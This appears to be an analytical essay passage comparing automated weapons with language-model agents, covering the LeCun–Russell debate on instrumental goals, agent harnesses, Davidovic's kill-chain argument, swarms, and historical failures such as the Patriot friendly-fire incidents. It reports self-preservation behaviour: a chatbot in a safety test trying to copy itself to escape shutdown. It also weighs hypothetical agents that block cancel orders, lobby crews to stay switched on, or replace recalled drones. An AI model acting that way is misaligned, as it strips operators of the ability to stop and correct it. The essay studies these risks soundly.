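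Suppose an AI agent is ordered to steer a patrol boat due east, a compass heading of 90 degrees. The boat is heading 70, so the agent asks its steering tool for 20 degrees to the right, but somebody has reversed the tool and the heading drops to 50. A rule like the torpedo's would now ask for a bigger turn to the right, taking the boat further off course. An agent built on a language model may notice that the heading moved the wrong way, infer that the tool is reversed, and ask for 40 degrees to the left, which brings the boat to 90. It might instead stop and report a fault. It might also fail to notice the problem, and it has no chance of noticing if it never sees the compass. But the agent can change its plan, because the model takes the result of each action into account when choosing the next one.

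Control engineers have known since the 1980s how to design controllers that discover which way their own controls work, so this ability is not unique to language models. A torpedo with such a controller would pass the reversed-rudder test, but it would have no response to a change that its designers had not provided for, such as a recall order or a harbour net. An agent with a general-purpose model may adapt to many kinds of change, including some that nobody anticipated.

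How widely a system can adapt matters more for safety than whether it is called an "agent". An operator who steps in changes what the system's actions achieve, just as a reversed rudder does. A system that can adapt only to a reversed rudder cannot work around the operator, but one that can work around almost any obstacle might, unless its aim gives weight to the operator's orders.

### Where does the system end?

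The torpedo fails the test only if we treat it as complete when it leaves the tube. If a shipyard had wired the rudders backwards before the sea trials, the torpedoes would have run the wrong way, and engineers would have rewired them or changed the software. The torpedo and its engineers together do adapt, so as a combined system they pass the test.

Training raises the same problem. In reinforcement learning, software adjusts a policy over many trials towards actions that earn more reward. A policy trained with a reversed rudder would learn to give the opposite steering commands from one trained with a normal rudder. The system therefore adapts if training counts as part of it, but if somebody freezes the policy and then reverses the rudder, it may fail just as the simple torpedo does.

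Yann LeCun used this distinction in a public Facebook exchange in 2019, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. Developers trained the systems in advance to optimize an objective, and the systems then carried out the task "with no regards to the objective", so they could not spontaneously depart from it. He added that nobody had a good design for a machine that could devise new strategies for an objective in the real world.

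That was a fair description of an image classifier, and it still fits many target-recognition systems, but it fits the AI agents of 2026 less well. The numbers inside a language model usually stay fixed during use, but its behaviour depends on the text it is given, which includes the results of its earlier actions. The patrol-boat agent can change its plan without any change to those numbers, because training produced a general ability to respond to evidence.

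A weapon in service should therefore be judged by what can still change after launch without help from people. The engineers' adaptations at the factory explain why the weapon works, but they will not help it get around the engineers.

### How strongly do language models pursue goals?

A model that can adapt may still make little use of that ability. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) tested how far models use their abilities towards a goal they are given. They used tasks with simulated blocks, such as building the tallest possible tower after taking unreliable measurements of each block. They also tested the necessary skills separately, including measuring, comparing options and carrying out a plan, and used the results to estimate how well each model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully.

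Suppose random choices would produce a 20-centimetre tower, and a model's separate skills imply it could build one of 30 centimetres. If it builds a 27-centimetre tower, it has achieved 70% of the possible improvement. This score distinguishes a model that cannot measure blocks from one that can but stops after a single measurement.

Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged it to try harder made only a moderate difference. These results are evidence against both the idea that a language model already relentlessly maximizes whatever someone asks for and the idea that it is not goal-directed at all. But the models date from early 2025 or before, and because the tasks measured pursuit of an assigned goal, they cannot show whether a model has a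 lasting aim of its own.

Behavioural tests treat systems as black boxes, a weakness that critics also found in the 1943 article. Wimsatt noted in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* that this was the main objection of Taylor, Scheffler and others. Researchers can now look inside AI systems, at least a little. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a grid towards a goal square. It did worse on harder grids, but performed about as well when the researchers altered a grid without making it harder. They then trained small programs to read information from the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

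A torpedo's circuit holds little more than an error signal. A model that represents its own position, the goal's position and some of the steps between them has more of what people usually mean by an aim. But this was one narrow task, and a map of a grid is much simpler than a model of operators who might intervene.

### A machine that did not evolve

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador claimed in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that machines lack a drive to survive, and the evidence above does not answer that claim. They argued that natural selection built survival goals into animals, and that intelligence evolved because it served those goals. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Even among animals, intelligence and dominance do not always go together. Orangutans are among the most intelligent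 animals, yet they are largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance.

Zador and LeCun thought that people would almost certainly weaponize AI, and that a third world war might involve armies of superintelligent robots. But they claimed that the robots would stay under human command.

*The Selfish Machine* agrees that two equally smart entities can have totally different aims, or none. Bostrom's similar orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The disagreement is about what happens once a capable machine has some goal.

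In the exchange that followed the article, Stuart Russell answered with a mathematical version of his coffee robot. A human switches the robot off with probability p, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The reasoning is the same as for the drone that disables its cancel order, except that the robot loses nothing by pressing the button, so pressing it is the best policy however small p is.

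Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution, since other people might retaliate. LeCun said that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and compared the example to building a car without brakes. With both objections added to the model, the robot presses the button only when p is greater than r + s, where r is the chance of failure through retaliation and s is what a safeguard deducts for harming the human. Russell is right about the example as he set it up, but it leaves out penalties a designer could add, as Zador and LeCun point out. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* later argued that the two sides should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best policy.

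LeCun's other replies are weaker when the machine controls weapons than when it fetches coffee. He said that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the cup, but an order to defend a border has no such end point. He also said that people could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared, as laws do for companies, but this depends on the machine letting them. Finally, he proposed a second machine built solely to neutralize a dangerous one. He thought it would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher in the exchange, understood Russell to be worried that such defensive robots would have weapons and could be misaligned themselves.

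LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this showed Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, and he cited it as evidence that companies do set bad objectives. LeCun drew the opposite lesson because the company had noticed the problem and changed course. Bengio thought they disagreed mainly about whether people can handle misalignment. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell was not.

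LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. The behaviour of orangutans gives this some support, but it does not seem to be true in general. People did not evolve a drive for money, yet they work, cheat and sometimes kill for it because of what it buys.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and armies could select for AI systems that are good at keeping themselves in use. Selection can also work the other way, as it did when breeders made dogs far more docile than wolves. The result depends on which systems people choose to keep and copy.

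The evolution argument shows that a machine will not develop a survival instinct merely because it is intelligent. The argument is also enough to reassure us about a torpedo, which has no representation of being switched off. The lack of an instinct is much less reassuring in a system that can foresee an operator's intervention and act to prevent it.

### Borrowed characters

Language models complicate the evolution argument because they learn from text written by people, who did evolve. That text contains many descriptions of people who fear death and fictional machines that refuse to be switched off, and a model trained to continue it can produce the same behaviour.

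In *Role Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) proposed understanding chatbots as playing characters. On their account, the model itself has no wish to survive, but it generates the words of a character that may have one. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has usually chosen one, but a model may not have. If the user regenerates the model's final answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

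Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, took a chatbot's attempt to copy itself during a safety test as a sign that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reported that researchers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They had also planted a company email that said the chatbot was being shut down because the company no longer held that goal, and explained how the chatbot might copy itself to the new server. The result is poor evidence for a survival instinct because the prompt gave the chatbot both a reason to copy itself and a way to do it. Hinton told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it needs to survive. This is the argument about instrumental goals,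 which does not require an instinct.

The role-play view is a good reason not to infer a permanent character from one conversation, but a much weaker reason to feel safe, because a command that launches a missile has the same effect whichever character the model is playing. Shanahan and his co-authors warn that a chatbot able to act on the world could do as much harm as a person under serious threat if it plays a character with a survival instinct.

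How long a model keeps a role affects how long the danger lasts. A character that vanishes when the conversation ends cannot carry out a plan that takes months. However, an agent's software can save its instructions and notes and feed them back to the model at every step, which maintains the role for the whole task. A model that is only playing a determined air-defence commander may stay in that role for as long as the software runs.

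### Danger without consciousness

Some critics think it is meaningless to say a machine has aims unless it is conscious, as the philosopher John Searle argued in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that fearing a machine with malicious motives makes sense only if the motives are real, which requires consciousness. Searle may be right about malice, but Russell's coffee robot presses the button without any. It does so because of its reward and its options, which would be the same if it had feelings.

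The definitions from Orseau's, MacDermott's and Kenton's groups don't refer to consciousness, because each depends only on what the system does or would do. Consciousness could still matter indirectly if conscious systems turned out to behave differently. It would also matter for other questions, such as whether a person could wrong the machine by switching it off.

*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes an example that Rosenblueth and Wiener put to Taylor in 1950. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it. A human driver might feel pity and brake, and a court could punish the driver afterwards. But to get out of the way, the man needs to know how well the car can follow him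 when he turns.

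## What separates a general-purpose agent from an automated weapon?

A homing torpedo follows a fixed steering rule, while an AI agent can choose any action its tools allow. The agent's language model chooses each action after reading a written record of the task so far.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The model only turns text into more text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, gives it the text and carries out its requests:

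1. The harness assembles a prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the computer and the user's request.
2. The model can write a plan, and Codex has a tool for recording the plan and changing it later.
3. The model either answers the user or requests a tool, for example by writing a command that displays a file.
4. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
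5. The model reads the longer prompt and chooses again. If the command failed, the error message is now part of the text, so the model can try something else.

The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool. In Bolin's example, the user asks for a diagram in a project's description file. The model requests the file, reads it, makes the change and writes a message saying it has added the diagram. When the user complains that the diagram leaves out the bike shed, the harness adds the complaint to the record and the loop starts again.

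That record is the agent's memory. Codex sends all of it to the model at every step, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent might use its tools hundreds of times on one request. When the record grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If a commander told such an agent during a mission to stay away from a hospital, the agent would follow the order only as long as the shortened record included it.

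Codex limits the agent through instructions in the prompt and a sandbox. The instructions tell the model when to ask the user for permission, and they work only if the model follows them. The sandbox is a software barrier that restricts what the agent's commands can reach, whatever the model writes. Bolin notes that it covers only the tool that runs commands, so tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

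### Which truck holds the hostage?

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic gives the example of a commander at a military headquarters who tells such an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. Older command software could raise an alarm when something crossed a perimeter, but only if somebody had programmed that condition in advance. An agent could work out for itself what to look for. It might detect that three cameras had each picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, then name the most likely truck and give its reasons.

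The example is hypothetical, and Davidovic (2026) says in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed in practice. She identifies four features that make these agents attractive to armies and argues that each also creates a risk.

An agent with initiative does things that would otherwise need human input, and decides when to ask for it. If the cameras give conflicting information about the trucks, it can send another drone without asking. It might also remember that the shade of a tree once changed a vehicle's apparent colour, and accept a less certain match this time. An older system would consult a person at a threshold its developers had set.

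Interpretation is the ability to make sense of information that has no fixed format. Suppose drone footage shows four vehicles, a patrol reports "a small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request suggests a different number of trucks. Older software might average the numbers or discard one, while an agent could infer that the mismatch matters. Officers may find it hard to tell how the agent reached that conclusion, partly because language models' output involves some randomness.

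Goal-oriented behaviour, in Davidovic's sense, includes dividing an order into sub-goals and changing their priority. An agent told to keep control of the air over a sector might set sub-goals of watching the area, identifying threats and coordinating interceptors, then reorder them when a new aircraft appeared on radar. With each change, the agent could depart from what the commander meant.

Finally, dynamic memory lets earlier events affect how the agent interprets new ones. An agent that marked an area as low-threat six hours ago may raise the threat level because a new radar pattern resembles one that came before an ambush. An officer who sees the agent treat two apparently identical situations differently may not know whether it remembered something useful or made a mistake.

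Davidovic mainly worries about people losing their role in decisions, and she doesn't argue that agents will resist their operators. But instrumental goals are a kind of sub-goal, so a system that forms its own sub-goals, unlike a torpedo, could arrive at them.

### Autonomy is only one dimension

A weapon can need very little human help and still do only one thing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) therefore rates systems from 0 to 5 on four separate dimensions. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can change its surroundings, with physical changes weighted more heavily than changes inside a simulation. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single goal directly to balancing many sub-goals and, at the top, generating its own goals. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

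A Waymo self-driving car is rated 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but only 2 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, is rated 3 for autonomy and efficacy when it has tools, 4 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. The car acts more independently and affects the physical world more directly, while the model can do more kinds of task. By the same definitions, a radar-hunting munition such as the Harpy would rate at least 4 for autonomy after launch, but probably only 1 for goal complexity and generality.

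An army can raise a system's efficacy rating by connecting its model to weapons. A system that can make substantial changes, but only by advising people who then act, gets a 3. With the same model, it would get a 4 if it could make changes of the same size directly in the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that adding tools, memory or reasoning can change a system's ratings in a similar way. They present the efficacy levels as rough guides, so a 4 does not mean twice the danger of a 2.

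The table compares five systems in more practical terms:

| System | Who sets the goal | Actions open to it | Does it form sub-goals? | What it remembers | Typical failure | How people stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | The designer and whoever lays it | Explode | No | Nothing | It kills a civilian, perhaps years after the war | They find it and disarm or destroy it |
| Ship's defence gun | The designer, with threat criteria from the crew | Turn, track, fire | No | The tracks of nearby objects | It fires at a friendly aircraft that fits the criteria | The crew orders it to hold fire, often within seconds |
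| Loitering munition | The designer, with a search area from the crew | Fly, search, compare, dive, break off | No, its stages are fixed | Its target library and current signals | It attacks an object that resembles a target | They recall it if it has a radio link, or wait until it runs out of fuel |
| Targeting recommender | Officers who choose what it looks for | Rank and display possible targets | Usually not | A database of people, places or objects | It ranks the wrong target highly and an officer approves it | They reject the target or switch off the software |
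| Agent directing other weapons | A commander, in ordinary language | Whatever its tools allow, such as moving sensors or launching drones | Yes | Its orders, past actions, results and notes | It misreads an order or adopts a sub-goal that the commander would reject | They cut off its tools and also recall any weapons already in flight |

### Why criticisms do not transfer

An objection to one military AI system may have little to do with another. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Stop Saying "AI"*, which surveys military uses from weapons to office software. They compare AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which have many applications, and want critics and regulators to name the kind of system they mean.

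Their examples include two programs that help armies process intelligence. Clearview AI's face recognition, which the company has offered to Ukraine, raises concerns about ethnic bias and mistaken identity. Primer's software summarizes intercepted Russian speech, so its output hardly depends on a person's appearance. But it could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its developers had not trained it on the dialect.

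The concern with Israel's Lavender, which ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat, is that officers leave the choice of whom to kill to software. With the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can lock onto some targets automatically, Wood and colleagues are more concerned about reliability. Developers trained its software on more than 800,000 images, equivalent to only about nine hours of film at 24 frames a second, though carefully chosen still images can show far more variety than consecutive frames. Wood and colleagues have few objections to GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon program that uses a language model to search the department's rules, because it mostly retrieves documents instead of writing them.

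The same reasoning applies to the threat to humanity. Mines kill farmers, but they cannot foresee being disarmed, so the argument that a system might resist shutdown does not apply to them. No ship's gun has resisted being switched off in decades of use, but that is weak evidence that an agent able to read its orders and choose among many tools would not resist.

Some criticisms apply to more than one type. Wood and colleagues accept that intelligence software and target-recommending software can make the same mistakes, although the consequences may be more direct when the software produces a list of targets. They also say that a swarm has all the problems of its individual weapons and some of its own. An agent that takes its targets from biased software would inherit that bias.

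### An AI fighter pilot

An AI fighter pilot trained by reinforcement learning is hard to classify because it reacts skilfully to a human opponent but does only one kind of task. In tests that began in 2023, AI algorithms flew a modified F-16 in close combat against an F-16 with a human pilot, according to the *ACE* page of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, reported that safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never needed to during the dogfights.

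*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an AI pilot from an earlier, simulated competition. The AI switches between several policies, each specialized for one aspect of a fight, as the fight develops. This resembles forming sub-goals, but the developers provided the set of policies, so the AI can change how it fights but cannot decide to negotiate or ask for more fuel.

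Wood and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can produce strategies no human would consider, because it can train a system on millions of simulated games. An AI pilot could therefore surprise its makers even if it is a narrow system. They also cite the German company Helsing's claim that its AI pilot can gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. More practice may make the pilot better at air combat, but it won't enable it to plan a campaign.

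Such a pilot could learn to avoid being disengaged if disengagements during training reduced its reward and it had some way to prevent them. Training without disengagements would give it no reason to learn this. The evidence from the F-16 tests is also limited. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the test aircraft did not integrate real-world sensors, non-cooperative adversaries or missions beyond air-to-air combat.

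### Swarms and agents in command

A swarm can do things that none of its drones can do alone, such as surround a target or continue after heavy losses. If a defender has a 90% chance of shooting down each of 50 drones, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%.

Stopping a swarm has the same problem in reverse. If a recall order has a 98% chance of reaching each drone, the chance that it reaches all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. This calculation assumes the chances are independent, but jamming may affect many drones at once. Wood and colleagues therefore ask what an armed drone does after it loses contact with its swarm or the swarm's leader. They also point out that people may be unable to follow how a swarm reaches its decisions. But drones that coordinate only to find and hit vehicles are still doing one kind of task.

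An agent changes the combined system more when it commands the weapons. Scout AI, an American company, says that in a demonstration in California, its Fury software turned a commander's objective into a plan and submitted it for approval. Fury then directed a ground vehicle and several drones, adjusted the plan as conditions changed and assessed the damage. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* describes the drones destroying their target. These are mostly the company's own claims about a demonstration it filmed, so they give little idea of how the software would perform against an enemy.

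Suppose a similar agent commanded munitions like the Harpy. If an enemy switched off its radar and the munition broke off its attack, the agent could record the radar's position, send a camera drone to look for the vehicle carrying it, and then launch a different weapon. Each weapon would still work as its makers intended, but switching off the radar would no longer end the attack.

An operator's attempt to stop the attack could fail in the same way. If the operator recalls one drone without telling the agent, the agent may treat the drone as lost and send another. It can do this without intending to defy anyone, because replacing lost drones is part of its task. The operator has to stop the agent as well as the drone. The commander who approved the original plan may also not have approved the replacement, unless the software returns each change for approval. Testing the munitions one by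 one would not reveal either problem.

### What the human decides

Davidovic argues that a person's judgement may no longer matter much even if that person approves every strike. Most proposals for regulating military AI demand that people exercise judgement over the use of force, but governments and scholars disagree about what this requires. She therefore proposes that, at a minimum, a person's judgement must form part of an ordinary explanation of why a strike happened.

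Officers often strike one truck and spare another because of what the sensors showed and how somebody interpreted it. Davidovic says that if an agent chooses the sensors, resolves conflicts in the data and decides what to display, its choices explain the strike better than the officer's approval does. She concludes that the human role in that part of the kill chain is then ineffectual, and that armies cannot justifiably use these agents there for the foreseeable future.

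One objection is that people exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide every step. But she argues that an agent that translates orders into sub-goals and uses its memory to change its plans may produce results that neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain. Her reply is weaker for an agent with few tools and a small operating area, because its designers can settle more of the possible results in advance.

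Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that the agent handles too much data too quickly for people to supervise it in real time, so another AI would have to do most of the checking. That AI would also have to interpret its inputs. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to supervise the AI that supervises the agent.

Davidovic is probably right that nobody could check each inference, but some limits work without such checks. A lock that prevents any launch until an officer turns a key works however a language model interprets its orders. Davidovic argues that the model has to interpret even code that specifies when the agent must consult a person. That is true of an instruction in the prompt, but not of the lock. Her own recommendations include building parts of the control software that language models do not interpret.

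Critics also say that a human still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic responds with the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was seen nearby and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out that video confirms the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. Although she signed the papers, the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

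The comparison shows that a final approval can mean little, but the police officer in it is also human. Commanders have always relied on analysts to select what they see, and few people would say that this removes human judgement from war. Davidovic's argument therefore depends on whether a human or a machine makes the selection, and it doesn't show that the machine selects worse. It also doesn't show that humans lose control, since a military officer given misleading information can still refuse to fire. But that officer is less likely to notice if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, because the agent also supplies the evidence.

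Davidovic considers a ban on these agents unrealistic. She recommends better testing, stronger oversight and limits on how far removed human judgement can be from the result. She also urges governments to stop relying on human judgement as their main safeguard where it has become "window dressing".

### A difference of kind or degree?

Most of the differences between an automated weapon and a general-purpose agent are matters of degree, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say explicitly of generality. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which says an agent lacks autonomy "to the extent that" it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. By that definition, a Harpy with a stored library of radar signals has little autonomy, although nobody controls it after launch. An agent that learns during a mission that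 one of its sensors is unreliable has more autonomy.

Davidovic calls some agents fundamentally unsuitable for the kill chain, but even she accepts that developers could in theory have trained an older kind of AI to combine sensor data and set priorities. She thinks they probably lacked enough clean data. That obstacle is practical, which suggests that language models overcame it without becoming an entirely different kind of machine.

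The number of possible actions doesn't sharply separate a general-purpose agent from an automated weapon either. A gun that chooses 30 times in a row between turning, tracking and firing has 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, possible sequences, but all of them only move the barrel or fire shells. An agent that can write computer commands or send messages to people can take actions that nobody listed in advance, and some of them may affect whether its operators can stop it.

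A system can resist a cancel order only once it can both foresee the order and block it, like the drone in the earlier arithmetic. It can acquire these abilities gradually, as its model improves and engineers add tools. A general-purpose model that could only track targets and turn and fire a ship's gun could not prevent its shutdown, provided the gun could not point at the ship. If engineers also let it send messages to the crew, it could try to persuade them to leave it switched on.

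## Can automated weapons cause a catastrophe without having aims?

Automated weapons could contribute to a catastrophe without having goals that differ from their operators'. They could make mistakes, react to an enemy's machines before anyone can intervene, or work perfectly for a person who wants to kill. A naval gun, for example, can shoot down an airliner even if it cannot prevent its own shutdown.

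Automated weapons have already killed people by mistake, but not on the scale of a catastrophe. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least a million people across several regions of the world, over a period of minutes to several years.

### Five missiles on a Soviet screen

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in the bunker that received warnings from Soviet satellites when an alarm indicated that the United States had fired a nuclear missile. Four more warnings followed. Petrov reported a false alarm, although he could not be certain. According to Arab News, he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, not five. The satellites' computers had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile engines.

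Petrov told the BBC 30 years later that nobody would have objected if he had passed the warning on as real. But he did not command any missiles, so his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they could have waited to see whether ground radars detected anything. Reporting the warning as real might not have led to war, but it would have removed one of the few checks on a false warning.

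The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues in Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that an autonomous system with Petrov's information would have fired. That depends on its rules. A program that launched after five detections would have fired, while one that required at least a hundred, or radar confirmation, would not have. Petrov's reasoning could be written in a single line of code, but somebody would have had to think of it before the alarm.

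### Two friendly aircraft in Iraq

The Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile crew's screen wrongly showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically. When no answer came, the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard.

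The British inquiry, reported in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture and had not loaded a second set of identification codes. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left them relying on one means of identification, which failed.

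The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Theodore Postol, a weapons analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted parts of this account. He told The Register (*Patriot missile*, 2004) that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so there was no reliable record of what the crew saw. He also asked how software could confuse an aircraft flying slower than sound with a missile flying at twice the speed of sound. The inquiry's finding about broad criteria only partly answers that question.

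After the Tornado was lost, commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby so that crews could check again before firing, but they left the software in automatic mode. Electromagnetic interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". The officer only meant to prepare them, but in automatic mode the first launcher to become ready fired. On 2 April it destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*).

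The precaution had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. Maas and colleagues cite a theory of accidents that predicts such problems, because adding a safety measure also makes a system more complicated and harder to understand.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. In 1992, he had warned against relying on automatic mode. The mode's rules came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit, but the Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

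An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers supervising the Patriot system had trained for 12 years to focus on ballistic missiles, and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. The two mistaken shootings made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, although they amounted to only one for every 20,000 flights. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate per flight can mean that a large share of attacks are mistaken. The board recommended giving operators more control.

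### Twelve wrong attacks a day

A larger force would make more mistakes even if each weapon rarely failed. If an army kept 5,000 units running all day, and each made one wrong attack per 10,000 operating hours, the number of wrong attacks per day would be

5,000 × 24 / 10,000 = 12.

If each one killed five people, the deaths would take about 46 years to reach a million. The army would have plenty of time to notice the problem and withdraw the weapons.

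If automated weapons make an average of 12 wrong attacks a day and the mistakes are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a single day is only about one in 100,000. But units that run the same software have the same faults, so a faulty update or an enemy's trick that reaches them all at once could make them all attack wrongly together. The same average could also result from almost 14 months with no wrong attacks, followed by 5,000 at the same moment.

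An earlier Patriot failure shows how software can put the same error in every unit. The system counted time in tenths of a second, but its computer could not convert these into seconds exactly, so the error grew the longer it ran. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for over 100 hours, and its clock calculation was off by about a third of a second. A Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The radar therefore searched the wrong place for an incoming Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, according to government auditors quoted in The Register.

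The Dhahran battery failed to fire rather than wrongly attacking something. But any other battery that had run the same software for as long would have had the same error, and testing more batteries for a few hours each would not have revealed it.

### How a flash war might start

Weapons can also do harm when each one works as designed. Paul Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compares this danger to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examines the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. In Defense One (2015), he warned that many such systems malfunctioning together could rapidly get out of control and perhaps start a "flash war".

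In the 2010 crash, a large automated sell order met trading programs that reacted to falling prices by selling to one another. American share prices dropped by more than 5% in a few minutes and then mostly recovered. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market gave buyers time to return, but battlefields have no such circuit breakers, as Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018). Stock exchanges also later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can cancel a missile strike after it has killed people.

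Scientific American gives a simpler example from 2011. Two booksellers on Amazon used software that priced an out-of-print biology book based on the other's price. One program charged slightly less than its rival, and the other charged about 27% more. Each time both programs updated, the price rose by about 27%, so 55 rounds were enough to raise it from $50 to more than $23 million. Neither program was broken, and either would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

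Retaliation can follow the same arithmetic. If two automated forces each answer an attack with 1.2 times the force they received, the attacks are 38 times as large after 20 replies. If the multiplier is 0.8, they shrink to about 1% of their original size. At five seconds per reply, either sequence takes less than two minutes. Each army would keep its rule secret from the other, so nobody could check beforehand whether the two together would escalate.

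Sharkey imagines an accidental escalation on Russia's border in 2040. A robot tank shoots down an airliner because of a sensor fault, other machines on both sides respond, and within 22 minutes swarms of tanks are approaching several capitals while jamming prevents anyone from recalling them. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which a flash war ends in a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China, although neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons.

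No flash war has happened, and the comparison with markets is imperfect. A trading program can sell thousands of shares in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, but tanks must drive to the border and launchers run out of missiles. These limits give people some time to intervene, provided they can still reach the weapons. The danger is greatest with weapons that are already close together and respond within seconds, such as missile defences and rival drones over a disputed sea.

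### The Soviet system called the Dead Hand

The Soviet Union built a system, officially named Perimeter but better known as the Dead Hand, to retaliate if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. According to legend, a computer constantly watches for an attack and can launch the whole nuclear arsenal without human involvement.

Maas and colleagues describe a more limited system that people had to switch on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the arsenal semi-automatically, with a small number of human operators still involved.

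The journalist David Hoffman interviewed people who had worked on Soviet weapons for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). He writes that once certain conditions were met, the Perimeter system gave a few duty officers in a deep bunker the authority to launch. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the nuclear missiles. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, but by Hoffman's account the leadership did not build it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service. It is not publicly known how the system works today, or whether the officers would have any real discretion.

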